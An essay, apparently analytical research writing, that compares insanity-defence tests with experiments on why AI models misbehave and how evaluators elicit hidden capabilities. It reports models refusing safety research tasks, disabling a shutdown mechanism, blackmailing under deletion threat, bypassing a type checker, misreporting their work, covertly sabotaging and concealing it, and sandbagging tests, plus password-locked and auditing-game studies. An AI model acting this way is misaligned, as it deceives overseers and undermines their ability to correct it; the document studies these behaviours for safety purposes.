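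Mossman adds an objection that is harder to answer. A court that asks about knowledge has to tell a defendant who could not appreciate that his act was wrong from one who merely did not. This is Lord Parker's problem applied to understanding instead of will. Nobody wants to acquit a reckless man because he never thought about his victim, though he too has failed to appreciate something.

The knowledge test does not avoid questions of degree either. The Fifth Circuit replaced "lacks substantial capacity" with the seemingly absolute "is unable," but it took its reasons from an American Bar Association commentary that left room for degree. The commentary accepted that even psychotic people usually keep some grasp of reality, and relied on the flexibility of the word "appreciate" to allow for that. The psychiatrists at Hinckley's trial had already disagreed about how much feeling the word requires.

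These replies refute the claim that knowledge can be observed and control cannot. They are weaker against Morse's more modest claim that reasons are easier to judge than urges, because delusions often leave evidence from before the crime. M'Naghten, for example, had complained to the police about the Tories before the shooting. A man who struggles silently with an urge may leave no evidence of it except the crime itself.

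Rubin also thought critics had exaggerated the harm done by the insanity defence in general. In one Wyoming study, groups ranging from students to state legislators guessed that between 13% and 57% of criminal defendants pleaded insanity. The true figure was under 0.5%, and only one of the 102 defendants who entered the plea succeeded. Courts could also limit the control test, as another federal appeals court had done in the case of a compulsive gambler who transported stolen jewellery. It held that even if compulsive gambling was a disease, it did not necessarily affect his ability to refrain from a different crime. Rubin's main objection was moral. The majority accepted that some people can't obey the law, but to avoid mistakes it chose a rule that was certain to convict some of them.

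### What the change would have done in Maryland

While Maryland was considering whether to drop its control test, a governor's task force asked the state's hospital for serious offenders to estimate the effect. *Dissection of the Prongs of ALI* (Silver and Spodak, 1983) describes how nine psychiatrists reviewed the files of defendants whom the hospital had judged not responsible in a single year. Most files had three independent readers, one of whom had taken part in the original evaluation. Each reader gave separate opinions on whether the defendant met the knowledge test and whether he met the control test. The analysis covered 39 cases.

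| If only the knowledge test counted | Cases (of 39) |
|---|---|
| Still unanimously not responsible | 25 |
| Still not responsible by a majority | 1 |
| From unanimous to a majority for not responsible | 11 |
| From not responsible to responsible, by a majority | 2 |

The hospital's overall opinion would have changed for only two defendants. This fits the American Psychiatric Association's view that the control test is mostly redundant, but it gives less reason to hope that dropping the test would greatly narrow the defence. The psychiatrists nearly all agreed when they could rely on either test, but they would have disagreed much more often without the control test. Silver and Spodak warned that dropping it could produce more courtroom contests between experts, though supporters of the change expected fewer.

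The review has serious limits, most of which it acknowledges. The sample was small, and the psychiatrists knew that the hospital had found every defendant not responsible. They could not discuss the cases, as they would have at a staff conference, and discussion might have brought their opinions closer together. They also considered both tests side by side. A psychiatrist who has only the knowledge test might stretch it to cover a patient he believes deserves an excuse, and then even fewer opinions would change.

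Three of the 13 defendants whose results changed had bipolar disorder. In each of those cases, the original psychiatrist now found that the patient met only the control test. Morse would expect someone who looked closely at a manic patient to find a distorted view of reality that impaired the patient's understanding. But these psychiatrists, who knew the patients better than the other reviewers did, judged that the patients understood enough to be held responsible.

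## The case for finding a model's motive by experiment

The Maryland psychiatrists were judging acts that nobody could repeat, but an investigator can often rerun a language model from the same text. The model's answers vary between runs because the software picks each word partly at random, so the investigator can run the text a hundred times, count how often the harmful act occurs, then change one detail and count again.

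Researchers in model forensics argue that repeated runs of this kind can often show why a model acted as it did, though they don't claim to have a finished method. Aditya and Gerson think that investigators can sometimes find the cause when a single factor determined the behavior, and that more complicated cases are much harder.

### Mistake or misalignment

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) sort the ways advanced AI could do severe harm. An AI system is misaligned, in their terms, if it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. It makes a mistake if it doesn't know that its outputs will have harmful consequences the developer didn't intend. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line and burn it out because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. *If we had a misalignment warning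 shot* applies this distinction to single acts, based on whether the model knew it was violating the user's intent.

None of these researchers mentions the insanity defence, but their definition resembles its knowledge test without its control test. A model that knew but could not refrain would count as misaligned. On a literal reading, so would gpt-oss-20b, because it knew that directions in its maze were blocked and proceeded anyway, though hardly anyone would call walking into a wall a sign of bad intent.

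Like the 1843 wording of the M'Naghten rules, the definition concerns what the model knew when it acted, which is harder to establish than what it was able to know.

Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly, to cover any cause of harm that lies in the model or its training and that the model could in principle predict, even if it can't put that cause into words. In this sense, a lending system that marks down applicants from a minority group is misaligned, and so is a trading system whose training rewarded undetected fraud until it "honestly believed" that it was acting properly. But a model that jokes about death when nobody has told it that the user is at a funeral has only made a mistake, because the fact that made the joke hurtful lay outside the model.

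A court might well excuse a person whose mental illness made them sincerely believe what the trading system believed. A jury acquitted M'Naghten even though his false belief about the Tories came from his own mind. But Shah and colleagues group harms by remedy, not by blame, and the remedy for a bad belief that comes from training is better training and oversight, however sincere the belief is. The forensic researchers need a more ordinary sense of knowing, because they want to tell a confused model from one working against its users.

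### How an investigation works

One of Aditya and Gerson's investigations shows the steps. They gave DeepSeek R1 an easy maths test and a note that appeared to come from an earlier copy of R1. According to the note, the earlier copy had replaced hard questions with easy ones so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. They then used a form to ask R1 whether it had noticed anything suspicious, and R1 answered no in 46.9% of runs.

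Before looking for a motive, the researchers checked whether R1 had misunderstood the form and thought it didn't cover the note. They ran a version in which the earlier copy had tampered with the test for fun, which gave R1 little reason to protect it. R1 concealed the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs, so it understood that the form covered the note.

They then read R1's chain of thought in many runs to collect hypotheses. R1 often wrote that it and the note's author were the same model and should act consistently. This suggested a motive few people would have guessed, in addition to the more obvious one, that R1 objected to weapons work.

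Aditya and Gerson next looked for an edit for which the two hypotheses predicted different results. They changed the note's author to a whistleblowing employee and left the weapons in. R1 should have kept concealing the tampering at about the same rate if its main motive was concern about weapons, and less often if its main motive was consistency with its earlier self. The rate dropped to 7.4%, while the rates for other models fell by no more than half.

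R1's reasoning expressed doubt about its own note and an employee's at similar rates, 12.2% and 16.6%, which suggests that it trusted them about equally. The researchers also used resampling, regenerating R1's reasoning and rejecting any sentence that appealed to who had written the note. Concealment fell to 33.0%, which suggests that those sentences contributed to the decision but were far from the whole cause. The loyalty was also fragile, since R1 concealed the tampering much less often when the note no longer ended with the hope that its reader would understand.

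Nobody can look up R1's true motive to check this account. *Model Incrimination* therefore uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence, on the grounds that methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and the type checker

A case of apparent laziness shows how much experiments can reveal about what a model knew. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was given the small job of setting up a type checker, a program that scans code for values of the wrong kind, to run before anyone could save a change to a software project. It then had to save a change of its own. The checker blocked the save because the project already contained a great many type errors. Kimi could either fix them all or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

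Kimi's reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, or that its own approach was more proper than the user's. The investigators asked whether Kimi was avoiding the work on purpose and then whether it knew the developer would disapprove. These questions roughly match the two conditions in the M'Naghten rules, which are whether a person knew what they were doing and whether they knew it was wrong.

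| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi was avoiding the work | With fewer errors to fix, it should get round the check less often | The rate fell smoothly |
| Kimi thought it wasn't supposed to fix the errors | Asked about the task as an outsider, it should sometimes say so | It never did |
| Kimi knew the developer would disapprove | After cheating, it should more often choose a narrow review that would miss what it had done | It did not |

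The falling rate fits laziness, but it would also fit a model that gets lost among too many errors and gives up. This is Lord Parker's problem of telling "did not" from "could not." Kimi's remarks about effort count against inability, as does the fact that it avoided the workaround in most runs. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a separate benchmark, found a similar pattern in other tasks. Agents rarely broke rules to reach a goal, and making the shortcut more useful increased rule-breaking more than raising the stakes did. The benchmark produced no direct evidence that agents were planning against their users.

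The outsider question shows that Kimi was able to see what the task required, but not that it had this in mind while it worked. Aditya and Gerson found a gap of this kind when they asked Kimi to find a secret number using hints that were wrong 30% of the time. Kimi often read the answer from a file instead. Asked right afterwards whether its solution was legitimate, it said yes in 16 of 20 cases, but it never said yes when it read a record of such a run as an outsider. Aditya and Gerson suspect that Kimi had rationalised the cheating while doing it. If so, the answer a model gives as an outsider is good evidence of what it is able to know but weak evidence of what it knew at the time.

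The review test was the most direct test of misalignment, and its result is the hardest to interpret. Kimi may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice of review, or been willing to cut a corner but not to hide it. People often take shortcuts they know their boss would dislike and don't try to hide them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* concludes that the laziness was real and that there is no substantial evidence of misalignment, but adds that this conclusion could easily be wrong.

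Kimi's openness about the type checker is slightly more informative in light of the secret-number task. In that task, the researchers said that they had no logs and would disqualify any model that had cheated. Kimi then claimed in 4 of 20 cases to have found the number by a search it had never carried out, so it can cover up when it has a strong reason to. But the choice of review came with no such threat, so the comparison does not establish that Kimi thought it had nothing to hide.

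### Alarming acts with innocent explanations

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which closer study found a benign explanation for a worrying act. The list is meant to persuade readers that such explanations are common, so it can't show how often they are correct. The cases also vary in strength.

One of the clearest examples involves models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, even after being told to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who also advised Aditya and Gerson, found that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. The behaviour disappeared when the instructions stated that allowing the shutdown took priority. A model with a strong drive to survive would have had at least as much reason to resist after that clarification.

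DeepSeek R1's deliberate failures in the mathematics experiment received a longer investigation. Aditya and Gerson first reversed the rule, so that a low score would bring the bad consequences, and R1 then scored below half in only about 1% of runs. It could clearly do the sums. In the original version, its reasoning was full of uncertainty about what the user wanted. The researchers made two sets of edits to clear this up without ordering R1 to do its best:

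- In one, they deleted the prompt's remark about deployment, marked the passage on consequences as a note for developers, and made the document longer.
- In the other, they moved the passage into a log of deleted text, with a comment that the policy still applied but the model wasn't meant to see it.

R1 could still read that a high score would prevent its deployment, so a strong motive to be deployed would still have given it a reason to fail. Together, the edits cut the rate of deliberate failure from 60.5% to 4.2%.

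A simpler edit was much less effective. When the researchers only added a sentence saying they wanted an accurate picture of R1's maximum ability, R1 still failed on purpose in 34.9% of runs. In one run, it noted the sentence and then planned to get five answers right and five wrong so that it would be deployed. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the sentence had not changed how R1 interpreted the task, but the same run could also be taken as evidence that R1 wanted to be deployed. Deliberate failures fell steeply after the other edits, which makes confusion the better explanation for R1 overall but doesn't rule out a different motive in some runs.

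The same edits reduced deliberate failure in OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to zero. Aditya and Gerson are less confident about o3, because they could not read its full chain of thought. More generally, an investigator who tries enough edits will probably find one that works, whatever the behaviour and its cause. The evidence is stronger when two different edits aimed at the same misunderstanding both stop the behaviour.

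The innocent explanation is weaker for refusals to help with safety research. UK AISI tested three Claude models as research assistants in a simulated AI company and found no sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused certain safety tasks. Some of the work that Claude models refused was meant to make AI systems less inclined to preserve themselves, which raises the suspicion that the models were protecting themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied similar refusals by the later Opus 4.6 and found that the model may have mistaken the request for a jailbreak, an attempt to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. That finding is tentative and concerns a different model. The reasons UK AISI recorded were concerns about the direction of the research, the models' involvement in their own training, and the scope of the changes, none of which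 is obviously about trickery.

Other cases on the list are only partly benign. In tests that threatened Claude Opus 4.1 with deletion and told it to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, it resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs. Without that instruction the rate was 18%, so the instruction explains most of the blackmail but not all of it. The list also includes Claude Mythos Preview, which was so overeager to finish users' tasks that it used risky methods they would not have endorsed. Overeagerness is less sinister than scheming, but it isn't ignorance, and if the model knew that its user would object, the act fits the definition of misalignment.

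Another case on the list resembles the policeman-at-the-elbow test. Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would improve an older model's general maths ability, and it often just copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when the software made it state after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The investigators took this as a sign of poor judgement because they thought the reminder made Kimi notice the problem. But a model that already knew it was cheating might also stop once it had to report it.

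### Gemini 3.1 Pro in the simulated laboratory

Gemini 3.1 Pro's behaviour is much harder to explain as a mistake. In the simulation by Lynch and colleagues, it interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them covertly. In the run where it planted a useless file, the project lead had already told it that the decision was final and had restricted where it could post. Before reporting on the night's work, Gemini considered whether to mention the substitution and decided to leave it out. After the lead's questions forced an admission, it wrote, "I actively hid my actions to avoid detection."

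That statement adds fairly little evidence, because by then Gemini could hardly avoid the subject. Its decision to leave the substitution out of its report is better evidence. Investigators looked for this sort of concealment in Kimi and did not find it. Gemini's written reasoning could be misleading on its own, but it matches what Gemini did.

The other models' results make it less likely that the scene simply forces a model into secrecy. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly in 1 of its 20 runs, and the remaining ten models never did so in 200 runs. Many of them interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs. However, Lynch and colleagues had refined the scene largely by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model might behave just as badly in a scene adjusted to suit it.

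The best innocent explanation is that Gemini was playing along with a test. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treats such scenes as puzzles that call for an unusual solution, or as simulations without real consequences. Other researchers found that Gemini models sometimes recognise which misdeed a test is looking for and then commit it on purpose. A model that takes the scene for a test resembles M'Naghten's imagined defendant who doesn't know what he is physically doing, except that the model's belief is correct because the laboratory is fictional.

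Lynch and colleagues' figures give this explanation little support. Gemini interfered covertly in 7 of the 12 runs in which it said the scene might be a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. If suspicion of a test were the main cause, the difference between these rates should have been larger. But the samples are small, and a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

A more realistic version of the scene would be a better check, because Gemini should covertly interfere less often in it if it was only playing along. Such scenes are hard to build. UK AISI developed software for the purpose, and Claude models could not reliably tell ordinary tasks run in it from real use. They could still identify the alignment tests when asked, apparently because the test tasks themselves looked suspicious.

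### Where the method runs out

The same behaviour can come from different motives, some of which would never occur to a person. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 received search results that testers had filled with fake defamatory articles about Anthropic, and it invented different results. The model seemed to be deceiving people to protect its maker. Anthropic found that it had mistaken the articles for a prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack a model, and that training had taught it to ignore such text. An investigator who hadn't thought of this explanation could have run many careful experiments without testing for it. Finding a motive by experiment therefore relies on the model's readable reasoning to suggest hypotheses, and investigators could lose that source if future models reason in a form people can't read.

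An edit can also change more than the investigator intended. To test whether the pressure of an assessment made Kimi cheat in the secret-number task, Aditya and Gerson presented the task as a casual guessing game. Cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%, but Kimi also treated the task more often as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged it to look for the file. The fall may therefore understate how much the assessment mattered.

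Strong causes can hide weaker ones. In another experiment, Kimi K2.5 had to improve a funding email for a company whose main customer was using its product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. It warned the investors in 65% of runs. Moving the company to Sweden lowered the rate only to 59%. Once the researchers had removed several other reasons for concern, the same change cut the rate from 19% to 3%. If they had tested the change of country only in the original scenario, they would have concluded that it hardly mattered.

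The absence of a predicted result is the least reliable kind of evidence. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* advises investigators to change their minds very little when a prediction fails, unless they have good reason to think the experiment would have produced the predicted result if the hypothesis were true. This advice is sensible because badly built experiments are common, but it makes a hypothesis hard to refute, since an investigator can always blame the experiment. A capable model that was working against its users would make the problem worse, because it would probably act only where it had a plausible excuse.

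Investigators also need to recreate the incident, which is often impossible outside a laboratory. They need the full record of the session and a copy of the files from that time. For the PocketOS deletion, they would also need a stand-in for the hosting provider, because a test on the live system could delete the database again. Even a developer with access to a model's training may not find a full explanation. For example, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for the biased reasoning that Claude Mythos 5 showed in a real security incident.

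Given doubts about whether models have stable motives, the researchers use the word for any simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations. By that definition, Kimi's laziness is a motive if it predicts when Kimi will take shortcuts, even if nothing in the model resembles a person's reluctance to work.

These investigations had no known answer to check their conclusions against. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes a way to provide one, using two models that commit the same bad act for different reasons. In a rough version, an agent has to repay a friend $500. One model has secret instructions to send the money to an address that differs from the friend's by one letter. The other model pays the correct address, and the researchers then alter its record so that the wrong address appears everywhere, as if the model had seen no other. Both records end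 with the same wrong payment, and a good investigation should incriminate only the model with the secret instructions.

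## The case for measuring what a model can do and leaving its motive aside

An evaluator who can't establish why a model failed may still be able to find out whether it could have succeeded. Some evaluators think this is often enough. If a model does badly on a hacking test but hacks competently after a little extra training, its developer has to guard it accordingly, whether the bad score came from scheming, a misread instruction or a clumsy prompt.

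Barbara Wootton wanted the criminal courts to stop assessing responsibility altogether. The evaluators make a narrower proposal, to set motive aside when estimating what a model can do, and some of them still want to study motive for other reasons.

### What rests on a low score

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and many have safety plans that take effect when a model scores above some level. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that a model that hides an ability could therefore go into use with too few safeguards, without users or outside experts knowing of the risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to use state-of-the-art elicitation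 that minimises both under-elicitation and deception by the model.

A low score has many possible causes besides a lack of ability. The instructions may have been unclear. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) adds that agents can run into policy refusals, CAPTCHAs and technical breakdowns unrelated to the skill under test. The model may also have held back. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that a model that recognises a test may have a reason to do so, because a high score could lead to closer scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* compares the model's position to that of a prisoner whose warden asks him to show how clever he is by trying to escape.

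A score can also be too high. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Kimi K2 Thinking read the secret number from a file, so anyone who checked only its answer would have credited it with a skill it had not used.

### Deliberate and accidental underperformance

Strictly speaking, sandbagging is deliberate, but researchers often use the word whenever a model performs worse under test conditions than it can. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge the difference. Their models underperform in certain conditions because of their training, and stand in for models that might one day do so deliberately.

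A model can reason that it should fail, as models did in the mathematics experiment where a high score would have prevented their deployment. A developer can also train a model to fail in front of auditors. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) compare this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions. And training can suppress an ability by accident. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a developer who tries to delete dangerous knowledge from a model but only suppresses it. Another developer might train a model to stop refusing requests and get one that answers them badly instead.

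Some underperformance has even more mundane causes. Redwood Research suggests that a model might keep an aversion to harmful tasks after training meant to remove it, or might imitate how a person would do a task even when its own method would work better. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

A model may score below its ability because it reasons its way to failing, because a developer rigged it, or because the ability was suppressed by accident. Only the first case involves anything like a motive of the model's own. In the second the developer is the one deceiving, and in the third no one is. But the practical danger is the same in all three, because the model can do more than its score suggests. Elicitation is meant to close that gap whatever its cause, which is the main appeal of leaving motive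 aside.

Greenblatt and colleagues say a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of questions, and *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would get the model to exhibit it. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the ability itself. For example, a prompt can ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because there may always be a good prompt that nobody has tried.

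### Better prompts, correct examples and noise

The simplest way to bring out a model's ability is to prompt it better. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government testing bodies, advises evaluators to clarify instructions, adjust how much the model reasons before answering and run each question several times. They should make these adjustments on one set of questions and report results on another. Otherwise they may choose a prompt that happens to suit those questions and overestimate the model's ability.

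Evaluators can also give agents tools and better supporting software, which can improve results by a large margin. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an independent evaluator, in which differences in elicitation changed results on some agentic tasks much more than switching model versions did.

All of this works only if the model tries to do well once it understands the task and has what it needs. Redwood Research explains how a developer might defend that assumption by first training a version of the model to help with any request, including dangerous ones. This training would probably remove a general reluctance to do harm, because the reluctance would show up often. It might not correct a model that holds back only on a few important tests, since that model might never hold back during training.

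Fine-tuning on worked examples depends less on the model's cooperation. If something in the model makes it answer wrongly, training it towards correct answers should weaken that too. This works only if the evaluator has good examples and the model holds back on the training questions in much the same way as on the test. The examples must also draw on an ability the model already has, as the paper on Codex required.

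Training a model on examples written by people may not bring out its best work either. Redwood Research notes that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained to work like the humans could do worse. If people can't write good examples but can recognise a good answer, evaluators can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's better attempts. This works only if the model already makes some decent attempts.

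A third method adds noise, meaning small random changes to the model's internal numbers. Noise normally makes a model worse. But if a model is holding back, noise may disrupt whatever is suppressing its performance before damaging the underlying ability, so the model's score goes up. The method needs no worked examples, but it relies on the suppression being more fragile than the ability.

### Password-locked models

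These methods are hard to check on naturally occurring cases because nobody knows how much better the model could perform. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and much worse when it did not. They could then try to recover the good answers without the password and compare the results with the answers given with it.

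One worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as coding or mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information and is easy to memorise. Examples from one subject usually restored performance in other locked subjects too.

When a weaker model supplied the examples, the locked model often stayed far below its true level, however many it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this cast doubt on part of Anthropic's testing of Claude 3, which had used examples from an earlier Claude. Reinforcement learning was less reliable than good examples. It recovered most of the hidden ability in coding, but in mathematics the locked model's attempts were so poor that there was little to reward.

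These were small models, with around seven billion parameters, and the researchers had added the locks in a last stage of training. Locks added that late might be unusually easy to undo, so the researchers also trained some tiny models with the lock in place from the beginning. Those took two to four times as many examples to unlock, though that was still not many.

Later work has mostly confirmed the result for models of this kind. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) tested a new technique on eleven password-locked models, the largest more than four times the size of those from 2024. The technique recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between sandbagged and honest scores, about as much as fine-tuning did. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*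 (November 2026) still calls fine-tuning on a few correct examples the most widely adopted approach.

Le and colleagues also found that sandbagging looked different inside a model depending on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had produced it. A technique that works on locked models could therefore fail on a model that began to sandbag for reasons of its own. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that models trained to resist reinforcement learning can do so, though fine-tuning on examples quickly recovers the abilities they hide.

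Good examples will also become scarcer as models become more capable than the people and systems that supervise them. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tests whether poor examples can be enough. The researchers trained capable models to sandbag on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming, then tried to restore their performance using only weaker models as supervisors. Fine-tuning on the weak examples stopped the sandbagging, and reinforcement learning then restored full performance. Reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the models to exploit flaws in the grading.

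The combination worked only when the models couldn't tell training from real use. Models that could tell the difference were able to perform well in training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. Keeping models from telling the two apart may be hard, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites experiments in which models distinguished testing from deployment.

### The auditing game

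Researchers at UK AISI, with colleagues at Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, ran the most thorough public test of these methods. Taylor and colleagues describe a game in which a red team trained five models, some of which sandbagged on at least one test. A blue team, given the models and their scores, had to decide which ones were sandbagging. A password known only to the red team restored the sandbaggers' full performance, so the blue team's answer for each model could be checked.

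In a practice round with five simpler models, the blue team had 40 person-hours. It caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the honest models. The final game used five new models, and this time the red team tried seriously to win.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train them. It then had another 80 person-hours with training allowed. A classification counted as correct if the team put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger, or at 50% or less for an honest model.

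| Model | Truth | Blue team's estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models of sandbagging and said it was confident that only Cedar, a sandbagger, should be deployed. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its estimates because the rules rewarded high ones, but its judgement was still worse than random guessing.

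The team went wrong on Yew, for example, because it expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better. Yew was a copy of a small model, padded with extra layers that did nothing, and the team had been given the original as a trustworthy comparison. Ordinary failures, such as repeating a command that had already failed, therefore looked suspicious. Prompting was no more helpful, because honest models sometimes improved as much as sandbaggers did, even when the prompt was irrelevant to the task. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, correctly pointed to deception in Cedar, but they also raised false alarms, and the team didn't trust them.

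Training helped, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. For each test it tried, the team trained the suspect model repeatedly on a single transcript of a stronger model solving one problem. Cedar's scores rose sharply on one test after another, and the team reversed its verdict on Cedar. It also cleared Maple. But it ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking challenges, the only test where Oak held back. The team saw no suspicious improvement in Oak on the other tests, so it dropped its verdict that Oak was holding back, which had been its only correct one in the first phase.

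After the game, the researchers ran the missing experiment and found that one correct example raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points. A single demonstration of the relevant test had therefore restored full performance in both sandbagging models. Taylor and colleagues think the Oak result would have persuaded the blue team, although they already knew Oak was sandbagging when they got it.

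Honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the blue team kept suspecting it. The trusted comparison model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. In noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly perfect scores, because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the example. Those gains are therefore weak evidence that the models had been hiding any skill.

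The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, which is how much Oak had been hiding, but training on the single example raised it by more than twice as much. A large improvement after training therefore doesn't reveal how much a model was holding back. Treating the whole improvement as hidden ability is a fairly harmless error in a safety test, since it makes the model look more capable than it was.

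After the game, the researchers also tried adding noise to the models. For each task, they divided the model's best score at any noise level by its normal score. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on other tasks. Noise had roughly doubled the scores of models that were prompted to sandbag, so the method seems much weaker against sandbagging that was trained in. Picking the best score from many noise levels also produces some improvement by luck, which makes a small gain hard to interpret.

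Taylor and colleagues give no error rates for any method, because the two games involved only ten models and one blue team. Both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same original model, and all the tests had clear right answers. The researchers also caution that a model that sandbags for its own reasons might resist training more than theirs did. But such a model might have to use its written reasoning to decide when to sandbag, and an evaluator could read that reasoning.

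### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

The game showed that it can be easier to stop a model from sandbagging than to find out whether it was. To remove sandbagging, an evaluator only has to make sure that no model performs below its ability. If an honest model also improves, the evaluator gets a better estimate of what it can do. But an evaluator trying to detect sandbagging has to tell sandbagging models from honest ones, and may falsely accuse an honest model because it improved.

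The same could happen with malingering. A drug that left both real amnesiacs and people faking amnesia able to remember normally would settle whether a claimant could go back to work, but it wouldn't reveal whether he had lied.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train models on the tests to remove any sandbagging rather than wait for reliable ways to detect it. This is a strong argument for leaving motive aside when developers only need to know how capable a model is. Even with training, the blue team misjudged three of the five models, but the same training would have given a safe estimate of both sandbaggers' abilities.

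The recommendation is harder to follow outside an experiment. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that outside testers often cannot train a company's model. It may also be impossible to write a perfect example of an open-ended task such as research. Examples from other tests did not improve Oak's performance on the hacking challenges, so an evaluator who doesn't think to train on a particular task can miss what a model hides there.

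The institute thinks detection still matters, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. A developer who unknowingly trains the sandbagging away will get a more accurate score but will not learn that the model had been concealing anything.

### Whether elicitation can show that a model is unable

The usual objection to this approach is that tests set only a lower limit on ability. Passing shows that a model can do the task, but a model that fails may just need a better prompt or more training. Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that a lack of effort by evaluators does not fully explain the problem.

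Mahran's argument concerns the ability to tell inputs apart, which any task requires to some degree. If a model can make every distinction its evaluator can, it can also ignore any of the finer ones and answer as a less perceptive model would. An evaluator who judges only its answers can't tell that it is doing this. But a model that can't tell two inputs apart can't keep pretending that it can, because it has to give both the same answer, and an evaluator who can tell them apart will eventually notice. Similarly, a wine expert can pretend not to taste the difference between two wines, but a beginner can't keep pretending to taste it. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the model cooperated.

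This objection is serious for prompting but weaker for fine-tuning, which changes the model instead of just asking it another question. Mahran accepts that training can recover a locked ability, and applies the prediction that harder elicitation won't help only to cases where the elicitation leaves the concealment in place. An evaluator who relies on training must therefore show that it removes the concealment. A behavioural test of the trained model can't prove this by itself, because the trained model could also be concealing something.

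Redwood Research's answer is to test the elicitation method on models that developers have built to hide abilities in many different ways. If the method recovers all of those abilities, and there is a good reason to expect it to work in general, developers can be fairly confident that it would work on a model they don't understand. Redwood Research concedes that this is an argument by analogy, since every test model underperforms by design. The test also can't cover abilities that nobody knows how to bring out, because there would be nothing to compare the result with.

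Even a sound upper limit on what a model can do holds only for the prompts, tools and training methods available when the evaluator ran the test, and people keep inventing better ones. A developer who keeps control of a model can repeat the tests and respond, but one who has published the model's weights for anyone to download can't take them back. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore proposes that developers publish each result as a lower limit, state how they elicited it, and test especially thoroughly before a release they cannot reverse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that established evaluation methods cannot produce high-confidence estimates of a model's worst-case risks.

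### What a model can do and what it will do

The other main objection is that knowing what a model can do reveals little about what it will choose to do. Researchers call what a model tends to do its propensity, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) contrasts this with capability. NAAIMES leaves tests of propensity out of its guidance. Yet *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that models with similar abilities performed differently, in predictable ways, because of tendencies such as their willingness to take risks or to answer questions beyond their knowledge.

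The simulated laboratory in which Gemini 3.1 Pro planted a file of zeros is a starker example. Any modern coding agent can easily write such a file, yet most of the other models in that simulation never interfered covertly, so a capability test could not have predicted the difference.

Defenders of the capability approach can reply that an evaluator doesn't have to predict a model's choices if the model can't do serious harm. This argument applies to fewer dangers each year. The Singapore Consensus describes recent models, such as Claude Mythos, as increasingly able to carry out cyberattacks on their own.

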